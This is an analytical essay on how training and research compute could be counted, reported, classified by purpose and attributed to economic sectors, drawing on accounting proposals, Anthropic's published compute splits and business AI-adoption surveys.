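Anyone counting the training compute of a particular model also has to decide which jobs to include. This mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. According to Epoch AI, pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, then accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now use much more compute for other steps, such as generating synthetic data.

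The Frontier Model Forum recommends a narrow count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the forum's rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work. They propose counting nearly everything that went into a project. The Commission's guidelines fall in between. The table below applies all three to an invented project, with amounts in units of 10²⁴ operations.

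| Part of the project | Amount | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 30 | Count | Count | Count |
| Recomputation to save memory | 10 | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | 5 | No explicit rule | Count | Count |
| Failed and discarded runs | 20 | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model | 40 | No explicit rule | Leave out | Count |
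| **Total** | **105** | **30** | **35** | **105** |

If the developer leaves out any compute that the forum's rules don't cover, the same project comes to 3 × 10²⁵, 3.5 × 10²⁵ or 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only the last figure would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

To save memory, a chip can discard some results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass, which is called recomputation. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter to the usual six. The forum leaves recomputation out because it doesn't make the model more capable, while Casper and colleagues count it because the chips perform the operations.

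The forum argues that compute used on discarded versions of a model should not count, because those versions contribute nothing explicit to the final model. The Commission similarly excludes experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned from them. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions helped them find it.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would leave out compute for data that could be reused for other models, partly because a developer who buys such data would otherwise get a lower count than one who makes it. They would include compute for data that depends on the current state of the model being trained.

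One example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Choosing the moves generated the training data, so a rule that left out data generation would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models also increasingly learn from their own attempts at problems, so the choice of rule could become just as important for them.

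**Distillation.** In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper and colleagues criticise the Chinese company DeepSeek for reporting that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, since V3 had learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose cost the figure left out. It would be wrong to add the full cost of both, however, because DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's own base model. The pre-training of that base would then count twice. (Whether a student becomes as capable as its teacher is a separate question.)

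**Reused components.** Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer would count all ten, or 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models seldom produces abilities that none of them had. They admit that a developer could exploit this by splitting the work among many models of similar size. Casper and colleagues exempt models that someone else has released for free, since the compute used to train them is often impossible to trace. But they would not let a developer publish its own half-finished model and then claim the exemption for it a few months later.

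Most of these disputes disappear in an aggregated report. A failed run, a teacher model and a batch of synthetic data all use chip-hours, and a provider records those hours once, whichever model they were for. The office doesn't have to decide whether R1's compute "belongs" to V3. This is a strong reason to build the total from chip-hours instead of adding up the training compute of individual models, which could count a shared base several times.

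The disputes come back when the report divides compute by purpose, because someone has to decide whether generating synthetic data is training or inference. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers submit itemised accounts, with a line for each activity and an explanation of any estimates or exemptions. They have regulators in mind, but itemised accounts would also suit statisticians. If the definition of training changed in 2028, the office could regroup the old items and recalculate earlier years, which it couldn't do if developers had reported only a single number.

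Very small items aren't worth tracking. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, while Erben and colleagues would let developers skip the details of minor techniques that together make up less than 20%. The stricter limit seems better for a statistic because a technique that uses 15% of compute one year may use 40% the next.

### What a total would miss

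Even if companies such as Meta had to report the jobs they run on their own chips, they might count hours differently from cloud customers. A cloud customer pays for every hour it reserves, including hours when the chips are idle. A company with its own cluster may record only the hours when jobs were running. If it reported those, idle time would count in rented data centres but not in private ones. The office would have to ask both for the same figures, preferably with reserved hours and running hours listed separately.

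**Spreading use over several providers** hides the size of individual users and jobs, though it doesn't distort the total, since each provider reports its own share. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. When different companies run the clusters, none of them can see the whole job. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the speed available to each customer as well as the total number of operations. A short rental of a very fast cluster would then stand out even if the customer finished the job elsewhere.

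Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute behind those sales, whereas Anthropic pays when Amazon or Google serves its models. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this kind of compute may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. If Microsoft and OpenAI both reported the compute behind Microsoft's sales, the national total would include it twice.

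A country could count all the chips on its territory or all the compute that its companies use anywhere. Economists have the same choice when they measure a country's income. Either rule works if every country uses the same one. If an American developer rented chips in Norway, the hours would count twice in a world total if Norway used the first rule and the United States the second, and would not count at all if the two countries swapped rules.

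**Unregistered chips.** Owners of smuggled or resold chips may not intend to report them. Small machines are also hard to cover. Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti, a graphics card for gamers, has about a twelfth of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, and some students and hobbyists train small models on such cards. Collecting reports from them would be impractical, so any workable scheme needs a minimum size, and the office should estimate the compute below it from time to time.

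Sales figures offer a rough check on all of these gaps. If chip makers had delivered a million H100 equivalents to a country, those chips could supply about 2.2 billion chip-hours in a quarter of continuous use. If companies reported 1.5 billion, nearly a third of the capacity would be unexplained. Some of the chips might be still in boxes, idle, abroad or held by owners who don't report. The check can't distinguish between these explanations, but a sudden jump in the unexplained share would help direct an investigation.

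Invoices leave out chips that nobody has rented but include reserved chips that sit idle, so they can overstate how much compute customers use. Providers sell on-demand chips by the second or the hour but reserve others for days or months, so the overstatement is larger for customers with long contracts, including many of the biggest developers. Equipment failures matter much less. During the training of Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, yet Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

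### Which errors cancel in a trend

An aggregated report could be wrong about the level of compute and still be right about its growth. If the office overstated the true total by the same factor every quarter, the growth rate would be correct. Errors affect the trend only when they change:

**reported growth = true growth × (this period's error factor ÷ last period's error factor)**

A wrong assumption about utilisation therefore has little effect on the measured trend, as long as it is applied consistently. Epoch AI found utilisation figures for only 22 models, and among these utilisation rose by about 10% a year. An office that assumed a constant 40% would miss that increase, but the effect on the trend would be slight because the training compute of frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Using the H100 as the unit doesn't affect the trend either, nor does leaving out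 hobbyists, as long as their share of the total stays about the same.

A change of number format can distort measured growth in compute even if an office uses the same chip speed throughout. Suppose developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over two years, doubling the operations their chips performed. The office would miss that doubling if it always used the 16-bit speed, because its later figures would be half the true count. It would also miss it if it always used the 8-bit speed, because its earlier figures would be double the true count. The office could detect the change only from a record of the formats in use.

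Changes in coverage are probably the greatest danger. Suppose a country's compute use triples from 100 to 300 units, while the share on private clusters that don't report rises from 20% to 40%. Reported use would rise from 80 to 180 units, a factor of 2.25 instead of three. It is just as easy to overstate growth. If a large provider joined the scheme in the second year, its existing use would look like new growth. Statistical offices usually deal with this by also publishing growth for the companies that reported in both periods. That would work for a new provider, but it wouldn't help with private clusters that never report.

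The date assigned to compute can also distort the trend. Chip-hours are counted in the quarter when the chips run, but a total that assigns all of a model's training compute to its release date lags further behind actual use as training runs get longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Changes in accounting rules can distort the trend too. If developers began to include synthetic data in their training compute in 2027, the figures would jump even if chip use stayed the same.

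## Can training, research and customer use be told apart?

A rise in total compute use may come from research or from customers. The difference matters for tracking AI progress because research affects models released months later, while customer use mostly reflects demand for current ones.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that suggests how much the difference can matter. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed it. Progress in AI software depends on labour, from people or AI systems, and on the compute available to test their ideas:

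**software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If a developer doubled its research compute without adding labour, progress would be about 37% faster, since 2^0.45 is about 1.37. Doubling the compute that serves customers would not change the formula's result. The exponents are rough, but the reasoning behind them is sensible, because progress depends on having both ideas and the compute to test them. Tadepalli concludes that growth in research compute explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but nobody could check this against a total that combined research with customer use.

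### What a compute provider can infer

Workload classification means working out from technical signs what kind of job a set of chips is running. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably develop ways to recognise certain jobs, such as training a frontier model, from billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Providers would not need to read customers' code or data.

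This is plausible because the main uses of compute make chips behave differently. The table gives typical patterns.

| Sign | Large training run | Research experiments | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Thousands of chips or more on one job | Many separate jobs, mostly much smaller | Many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Minutes to weeks | No planned end |
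| Network traffic | Regular exchanges across the whole cluster | Similar exchanges within smaller groups | Requests and answers passing to and from the outside world |
| Power | High day and night, with chips rising and falling together | Irregular | Higher when customers are awake |

In a large training run, each group of chips processes different text and calculates changes to the model's parameters. The groups then combine their results before the next step. This produces bursts of network traffic across the cluster, and power use often dips while the chips wait for one another. Copies of a model that serve customers don't need to coordinate this way. One can summarise a contract while another writes a poem.

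Suppose two customers each rent 8,000 H100s for 30 days. Both invoices show 5.76 million chip-hours. The first customer's chips all dip in power use at the same moments, and little data leaves the building. The second customer's power use peaks in the afternoon and falls at night, and requests arrive constantly from the internet. The provider could be fairly confident that the first customer was training a model and the second was serving one to users.

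Many jobs are less typical. A company using a model to sort millions of archived documents has no customers waiting for answers, so its chips may run at full power all night. A hospital adapting a small model to its own records may train it on eight chips in an hour. A classifier that relied on power patterns or cluster size could put both jobs in the wrong category, even though neither organization is trying to hide anything.

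An aggregated report can tolerate some mistakes of this kind. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of training hours and 90% of serving hours, and the true split is 60 million hours of training and 40 million of serving. The provider would report 58 million hours of training: 54 million correctly labelled, plus 4 million that were really serving. If the true split moved to 80 and 20, the report would show 74 million. It would understate the growth in training (28% instead of 33%), but the direction would be right. An office that knew the error rates could even undo the distortion:

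**true training hours = (reported training hours − 0.1 × total hours) ÷ 0.8**

To learn the error rates, the office would need a sample of jobs whose purpose it already knew, and it would have to renew the sample as training methods changed. The correction also assumes that customers don't adapt to the classifier. Heim and colleagues list robustness to evasion as an unsolved problem. Robustness matters most when a classification triggers a legal duty, because customers have little reason to spend money disguising a job if the classification only feeds a national statistic and has no consequences for them.

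A provider can't infer much about the purpose of research. Two experiments of the same size may look identical from outside, even if one tests whether a model deceives its users and the other makes it better at mathematics. Heim and colleagues say that providers can't currently check finer details, such as the type of training data or whether a developer ran a particular test of a model, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They suggest that, with more research, "confidential computing" services might let customers prove such details without revealing the data. For now, a provider could at best separate large training runs and customer use from everything else.

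### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Even that rough division is becoming harder to make, because developers now use a great deal of inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. To train a model to write better programs, a developer might use inference to generate 32 solutions to each of many problems, then run every solution through automatic tests. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters according to the results.

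Writing those 32 solutions is inference. The chips generate text one token at a time, as they would for a paying customer. They need to receive the model's new parameters from time to time, but they don't need to exchange adjustments after every step. A provider might therefore see heavy inference with little outside traffic. That pattern suggests training, but chips that generate synthetic data or run a company's own programming assistants would look much the same. A classifier based only on chip activity would have labelled nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute as inference, because it went into choosing moves, even though its whole purpose was training.

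Some compute also serves two purposes. When a lawyer asks Claude to summarise a contract, the chip-hours serve a customer, but if the conversation later becomes training material, they have also helped to improve a model. The provider can't see this second use, because the decision to train on the conversation may come months after the invoice.

A useful record would therefore give each job two labels, one for what the chips did and one for why. Dean and Larsen do roughly this in their scheme for developers. They count evaluations, the company's own coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as "internal inference", then divide it into work that makes models more capable and work that serves safety. Providers may be able to supply the first label, but only developers can supply the second.

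### What Anthropic has published

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12%.

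Both figures are shares of Anthropic's research and development compute, not its total compute. They may overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research, so adding them up doesn't show that the other 82% was ordinary research led by people.

A share of compute is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. The share can also change when the amount of safety work doesn't. Suppose safety researchers use 6 of 100 units of compute, and a large training run using 40 units ends. If those chips then stand idle for a week, the safety share rises to 10% (6 of 60), so data from a single week in July can't show whether 6% is normal.

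The same article reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This doesn't contradict the 12%, because it measures who does the work rather than how many chips the work takes. An AI agent may use very little compute to spend a day rewriting software, while a training run that people planned may occupy a large cluster for weeks.

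Anthropic's October 2026 share filing instead separates research and development from the cost of serving customers, which Downing reports was less than a third of the compute bill. The July snapshot divides only the research part. If research made up two-thirds of the $8.9 billion bill for the first half of the year and the July shares were typical, safety work would have accounted for about 4% of the total, or some $360 million.

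That estimate gives only a sense of scale. The filing covers January to June, whereas the snapshot covers one week in July. The filing also counts dollars instead of chip-hours, and the two can differ if, for example, research runs on expensive new chips while older ones serve customers. If Anthropic published chip-hours by purpose for the same period as its accounts, readers could combine the two without guessing.

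Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This is convincing for total compute, which outsiders can compare with invoices, chip deliveries and electricity use, but much less so for how it is divided among uses. An invoice looks the same for an hour of safety research as for an hour spent making a model more capable, so the evidence for the 6% comes mainly from Anthropic's own records.

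Anthropic planned to let outsiders examine such records. It said it would give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measurements like the ones it had just published. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks.

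METR's headline findings concern the speed of Anthropic's research, and they neither confirm nor correct the 6% and 12% figures. It is unclear whether any outsider has reviewed the July split. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Outside access on this scale is a real advance on self-reporting, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's own account of how it divided its compute.

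### A scheme for regular disclosure

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way for developers to routinely publish how they divide their compute between uses. They want to slow AI development by moving compute from research that makes models more capable to other uses. They estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. A reader who doubts that estimate or opposes a slowdown could still want the disclosures. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

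Each entry in the company's job database would include details specific to the type of work. A research job would be logged with its code and datasets, and a request to a model with its number of tokens. The company would also keep transcripts of requests, except where a customer's contract forbids this. Links between entries would show which jobs or requests led to others. If an engineer asked an AI agent to test an idea and the agent started an experiment on 500 chips, the log would link the experiment to the agent. An auditor could then see that both were part of the same research, even though the agent's own work was inference.

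The company would decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work, meaning any work that makes models more capable. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing training data, training itself, and internal inference that supports any of these. AI systems and people would share the sorting. Anthropic has tried something similar to measure AI-led research. According to IT之家, it drew up a sample of about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and had Claude investigate how much of the work AI did, with a separate Claude model grading the results. Sorting on this scale is practical, but an auditor would have to regrade a sample because the company's own model would be judging the company's work.

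**Idle compute.** The company would next estimate how much of its compute was switched off or unused, including spare machines, equipment under repair and new racks not yet in service. This lets it compare the log with the invoices. If providers billed a developer for 100 million chip-hours and its log contained 93 million, 7 million should have been idle. A provider could check that claim fairly easily, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

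The company would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its chip conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of projects that it had classified as non-capabilities research, for example 30 of them, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, a single sample would include no misclassified projects about 55% of the time, but 13 reports over six months would almost certainly include at least one. Someone would still have to recognise the mistake from the company's own description.

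An independent auditor would then verify the disclosure. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the auditor has to check both that the compute it can see follows the claimed split and that the company isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see. Compute providers' invoices could help a good deal with finding hidden compute, but only a little with checking the split.

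Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two examples. The shares are invented and do not describe any company.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
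| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** |

A company could move from the first column to the second while its total compute stayed the same. The compute it uses to improve its models would fall by more than two-thirds, but an aggregated report with no split by purpose would show no change.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for ways around it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under such pressure. If this means 6% of a company's compute, the error is small compared with a fall from 64% to 19%. But it is larger than the 4% for non-capabilities research in the first column, and a company that reported 15% under a 15% cap might be at 21%. Audited disclosures could therefore reveal a large shift away from building better models, but they would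 need to be much more accurate to show whether a company had doubled its safety research.

To combine several companies' disclosures, an office would need chip-hours as well as percentages. If one developer spends 60% of 2 million H100 equivalents on capabilities work and another spends 40% of 1 million, the simple average is 50%, but the combined share is 1.6 million out of 3 million, or 53%. The gap would be wider if the companies differed more in size.

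### What counts as capabilities work?

Even an honest company would have trouble classifying some of its research. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may make the model safer and may also help engineers build a better one. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also benefits safety, but they admit that a precise definition is hard to give.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest judging a definition by its practical effects. Restricting compute for the activities it covers should slow progress substantially, even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the restriction. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They reject counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, even though that would meet these criteria,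 because they think companies should be able to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because public access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

Their definition leans towards counting too much, because they think wrongly including a harmless project is a smaller mistake than wrongly leaving out one that speeds up progress. Activities that use very little compute hardly matter either way. If the boundaries proved too hard to police, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

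Counting mixed or disputed research as capabilities work makes sense for a cap, where a loophole could defeat the purpose. But if a statistical report counted most safety research this way, readers couldn't tell whether developers were doing more of it. An aggregated report could instead have three rows, for work that clearly improves capabilities, work that clearly doesn't, and mixed or disputed work. Someone designing a cap could add the third row to the first, and someone studying safety research could look at all three. Growth in the third row would also suggest that the definitions were becoming less useful.

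Companies also have reasons to choose flattering labels. A company that wants to appear responsible may describe borderline research as safety work, and a cap on capabilities research would give it a much stronger reason to do so. This can distort the figures even if nobody lies, because a manager who knows which label the company prefers can use it in every doubtful case, and each decision may look reasonable by itself.

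If companies consistently classified compute in their own favour, the reported level would be wrong but the trend would be mostly unaffected, as with a wrong but constant assumption about utilisation. The danger is greatest when the incentive changes. If a cap took effect in January and companies relabelled a tenth of their research that month, the figures would show a slowdown that hadn't happened. An office could guard against this by collecting itemised records under fixed definitions for a year or so before any cap applied.

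To deter misreporting, Dean and Larsen propose that companies first publish the split in the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial disclosures or under a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check their companies' figures more carefully to make sure they weren't lying.

Financial disclosures could also discourage companies from mislabelling compute. Investors look at gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and a company can improve it by counting more of its compute as research. A company that wants to show regulators restraint in AI development would instead count less as research and more as customer use. If it had to publish one split for both audiences, covering the same months and chips, mislabelling compute to please one would make it look worse to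 the other.

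## Can compute use be broken down by sector?

Heim and colleagues hoped that aggregated data would let governments track AI across sectors such as health care, finance, science and defence. Compute providers know which companies rent their chips, but most organisations that use AI buy software instead, often from a company that itself buys access to another company's model.

### A hospital's notes

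Suppose a hospital subscribes to a product that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The software company that makes the product has no model of its own, so it sends each transcript to Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, which sells access to other companies' models. Anthropic pays for the chips that process the request. Each of these organisations records different information about the same note.

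| Organisation | What it records | Its sector |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chip-hours charged to Anthropic, and tokens sold to the software company | Technology |
| Anthropic | Tokens processed and chips used | Technology |
| Software company | Notes written for each hospital | Technology |
| Hospital | A subscription fee | Health care |

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's industry code as 7372, prepackaged software. The note-taking company would probably have the same code. Only the hospital belongs to health care, and it couldn't report the chip-hours to a statistical office because its invoice doesn't mention them. The health care row of a quarterly report would therefore cover little more than the hospitals and medical companies that rent chips themselves.

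### How much use passes through cloud marketplaces

Marketplaces handle a large part of Anthropic's sales. Sales through Amazon and Google were about $2.16 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' findings from a confidential version of the company's filing, relayed by 龙 (2026) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. That was 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, put the share at more than 40%, including sales through Microsoft, and point out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each company.

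The share of compute is smaller, because most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training. Epoch AI estimated that Claude use through other companies' clouds accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. It based this on a report that Anthropic had paid cloud companies $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. It assumed that they kept 20% to 40% of each sale, which implied sales of about $1 billion. But Reuters calculated that the clouds kept about 16% of each sale, and the sales in the filing are about twice Epoch AI's figure. If compute rose in proportion to sales, the share would be closer to 20%.

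According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts since the two companies renegotiated their deal in April 2026. If one hospital's notes went through Claude on Amazon's cloud and another's through an OpenAI model on Microsoft's, the first hospital's chip-hours would appear in Anthropic's account and the second's in Microsoft's own use, solely because the contracts differ.

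Marketplace revenue is only a rough guide to how much use is hard to trace. Anthropic may know many of its marketplace customers, since it sets the prices and counts itself as the seller. But some customers, whether they buy through a marketplace or directly from Anthropic, are software companies, and Anthropic is a step further removed from the organizations that use their software, such as hospitals.

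### Direct customers or final users

Carbon accounting involves a similar choice. A steelworks burns coal to make a beam, and a builder puts the beam into a new hospital. Production-based accounts assign the emissions to the steel industry, while consumption-based accounts assign them to the hospital. Production-based accounts need only the steelworks' fuel records. Consumption-based accounts also need data on who bought what from whom, which researchers usually estimate from national tables of how much each industry buys from every other.

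An office that assigned compute to the direct customer's sector would need each customer's chip-hours and industry code. Both are easy to get and check, and the method gives the right sector for a bank that trains its own fraud detector on rented chips. Such users matter because the largest AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, the figures would change whenever customers changed how they bought AI. If a hospital stopped renting chips and switched to a product built on Claude, health care's measured compute would fall even if the hospital's doctors used AI more than before.

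To assign compute to the final user, the office would have to trace it through the whole chain of sellers. Suppose Anthropic logs 100,000 chip-hours for the note-taking company's requests in a quarter, and the company reports that 80% of its tokens came from hospitals and 20% from insurers. The office would move 80,000 chip-hours from technology to health care and 20,000 to finance. To do this, it would need token counts from every seller, a breakdown of each software company's customers, and the chip-hours each model uses per token.

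Developers guard that last number because it reveals their costs. Anthropic's filing doesn't even give the total number of tokens its models processed for customers. Strauss and O'Reilly want US financial regulators to require such figures, as they already require oil and gas producers to report their output, average price and average cost. They also call for a common definition of a token. Their proposals are meant for investors, but statisticians would need the same definition to add up use across developers.

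The office could avoid counting tokens by dividing compute among sectors according to their spending, as researchers often do with carbon emissions. Using developers' revenue to measure that spending is risky because developers record sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) uses the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100, whereas OpenAI records only its share of certain sales, which was 20%, or $20, under its old arrangement with Microsoft. An office that relied on the developers' accounts would give such an OpenAI customer a fifth of the weight of an Anthropic customer who spent the same amount.

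Research compute has no final user yet, so most of Anthropic's compute spending couldn't be traced to a sector such as health care or banking. It would be better for the office to report research compute in a separate row and trace only inference to sectors. If it spread research compute over all customers instead, health care's figure would jump whenever Anthropic began a large training run, even if hospitals used AI no more than before.

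A simpler compromise would be to classify software companies by the market they serve. A company that sells only medical note-taking software would count as health care, whatever its official industry code. Compute used for general products, such as office software, would still need to be split by customers' sectors or reported in a separate row.

Science and defence are harder to separate out, because standard industry codes don't treat either as a single sector. A university counts as education, while drug companies and makers of fighter jets usually count as manufacturing. The office would have to ask what the compute was for. A defence row might also contain so few organisations that publishing it would reveal their individual usage.

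### An hour of compute is worth more in some sectors

Even if all compute could be attributed to the correct sector, chip-hours wouldn't be comparable between sectors. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to systems that choose advertisements and posts. Each choice matters little, but Meta makes an enormous number of them. Medical notes take far less compute. If a model with 100 billion parameters processes 5,000 tokens for each note, using two operations per parameter for each token, a note takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. An H100 running at 30% of its 8-bit speed could do that in under two seconds, so a million notes would take fewer than 500 chip-hours.

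Biology models can be small as well. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousandth of the general threshold. Training a model at that threshold on H100s, with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, would take about 70,000 chip-hours. A million H100s used to choose advertisements would reach that total in about four minutes. A ranking of sectors by chip-hours would therefore put advertising far above biology, even though a biology model might help to design a drug or a pathogen. It would also put advertising far above specialised military AI, which Sastry and colleagues warn could pose major risks while using little compute.

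Compute per task also varies between jobs. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared the tokens used in work conversations. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Tasks from better-paid occupations generally took more tokens, with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist checking whether two drugs interact may need very little compute to get a valuable answer.

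### Asking businesses directly

The US Census Bureau avoids the attribution problem by asking businesses whether they use AI. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), the bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million so that each business answers once every twelve weeks. A hospital that uses the note-taking product can answer yes, and the bureau counts it under health care.

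The figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and, for later results of the same survey, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Sector | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | End of survey period |
|---|---:|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 3 May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 3 May 2026 |
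| Retail trade | About 14% | 3 May 2026 |
| All sectors | 19.8% | 3 May 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | 4 October 2026 |
| All sectors | 24.6% | 4 October 2026 |

In November 2025, the figure was 18.1% for health care and 17.3% for all businesses, and the gap has since widened. Earlier figures aren't comparable because the bureau changed its question that month. It used to ask about AI used "in producing goods or services", which many respondents could take to exclude drafting emails. It now asks about AI used in any business function.

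The survey counts a hospital with 5,000 employees and a dentist with two as one business each, although large businesses use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put use at 18% of businesses around the end of 2025, but at 32% when each business was weighted by its number of employees. According to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026), the survey represents all businesses with employees except farms, so it leaves out the armed forces, the main users of AI in defence. Some managers may also report that they don't use AI because they don't realise their software contains it.

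Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's rate for that month as 55.9% and explains that it covers only businesses in Ramp's own transaction data. The Census survey is the best of these for comparing sectors, because its sample is designed to represent the whole economy and it repeats the same question every two weeks.

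A yes-or-no question can't show how much a business uses AI. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Results can also differ depending on whether a survey asks businesses or workers. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on national Census data, places manufacturing in the lower half of sectors for AI use. But the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that, in a survey of workers, use of generative AI grew fastest in manufacturing.

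### What developers learn from their users

AI developers can examine transcripts of how their models are used. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses Claude to answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use (Anthropic, 2026, January edition). Anthropic also matches tasks to the occupations that usually perform them. This method provides far more information about intensity of use than a business survey does, including how many tokens a task takes and how much decision-making is left to Claude.

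But a person's occupation doesn't show which sector they work in, since a programmer at a hospital and a programmer at a bank would both count under computing. A task doesn't reliably identify the person's occupation either. In the June edition, managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers often use Claude for other things.

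The index also covers only Claude, and its data on software that calls the model include only requests sent directly to Anthropic. The hospital's notes went through Amazon, so the index would miss them, along with the rest of the marketplace traffic that brings in more than 40% of the company's revenue. If hospitals and banks prefer to buy AI through a cloud company they already use, the index would understate their use in particular.

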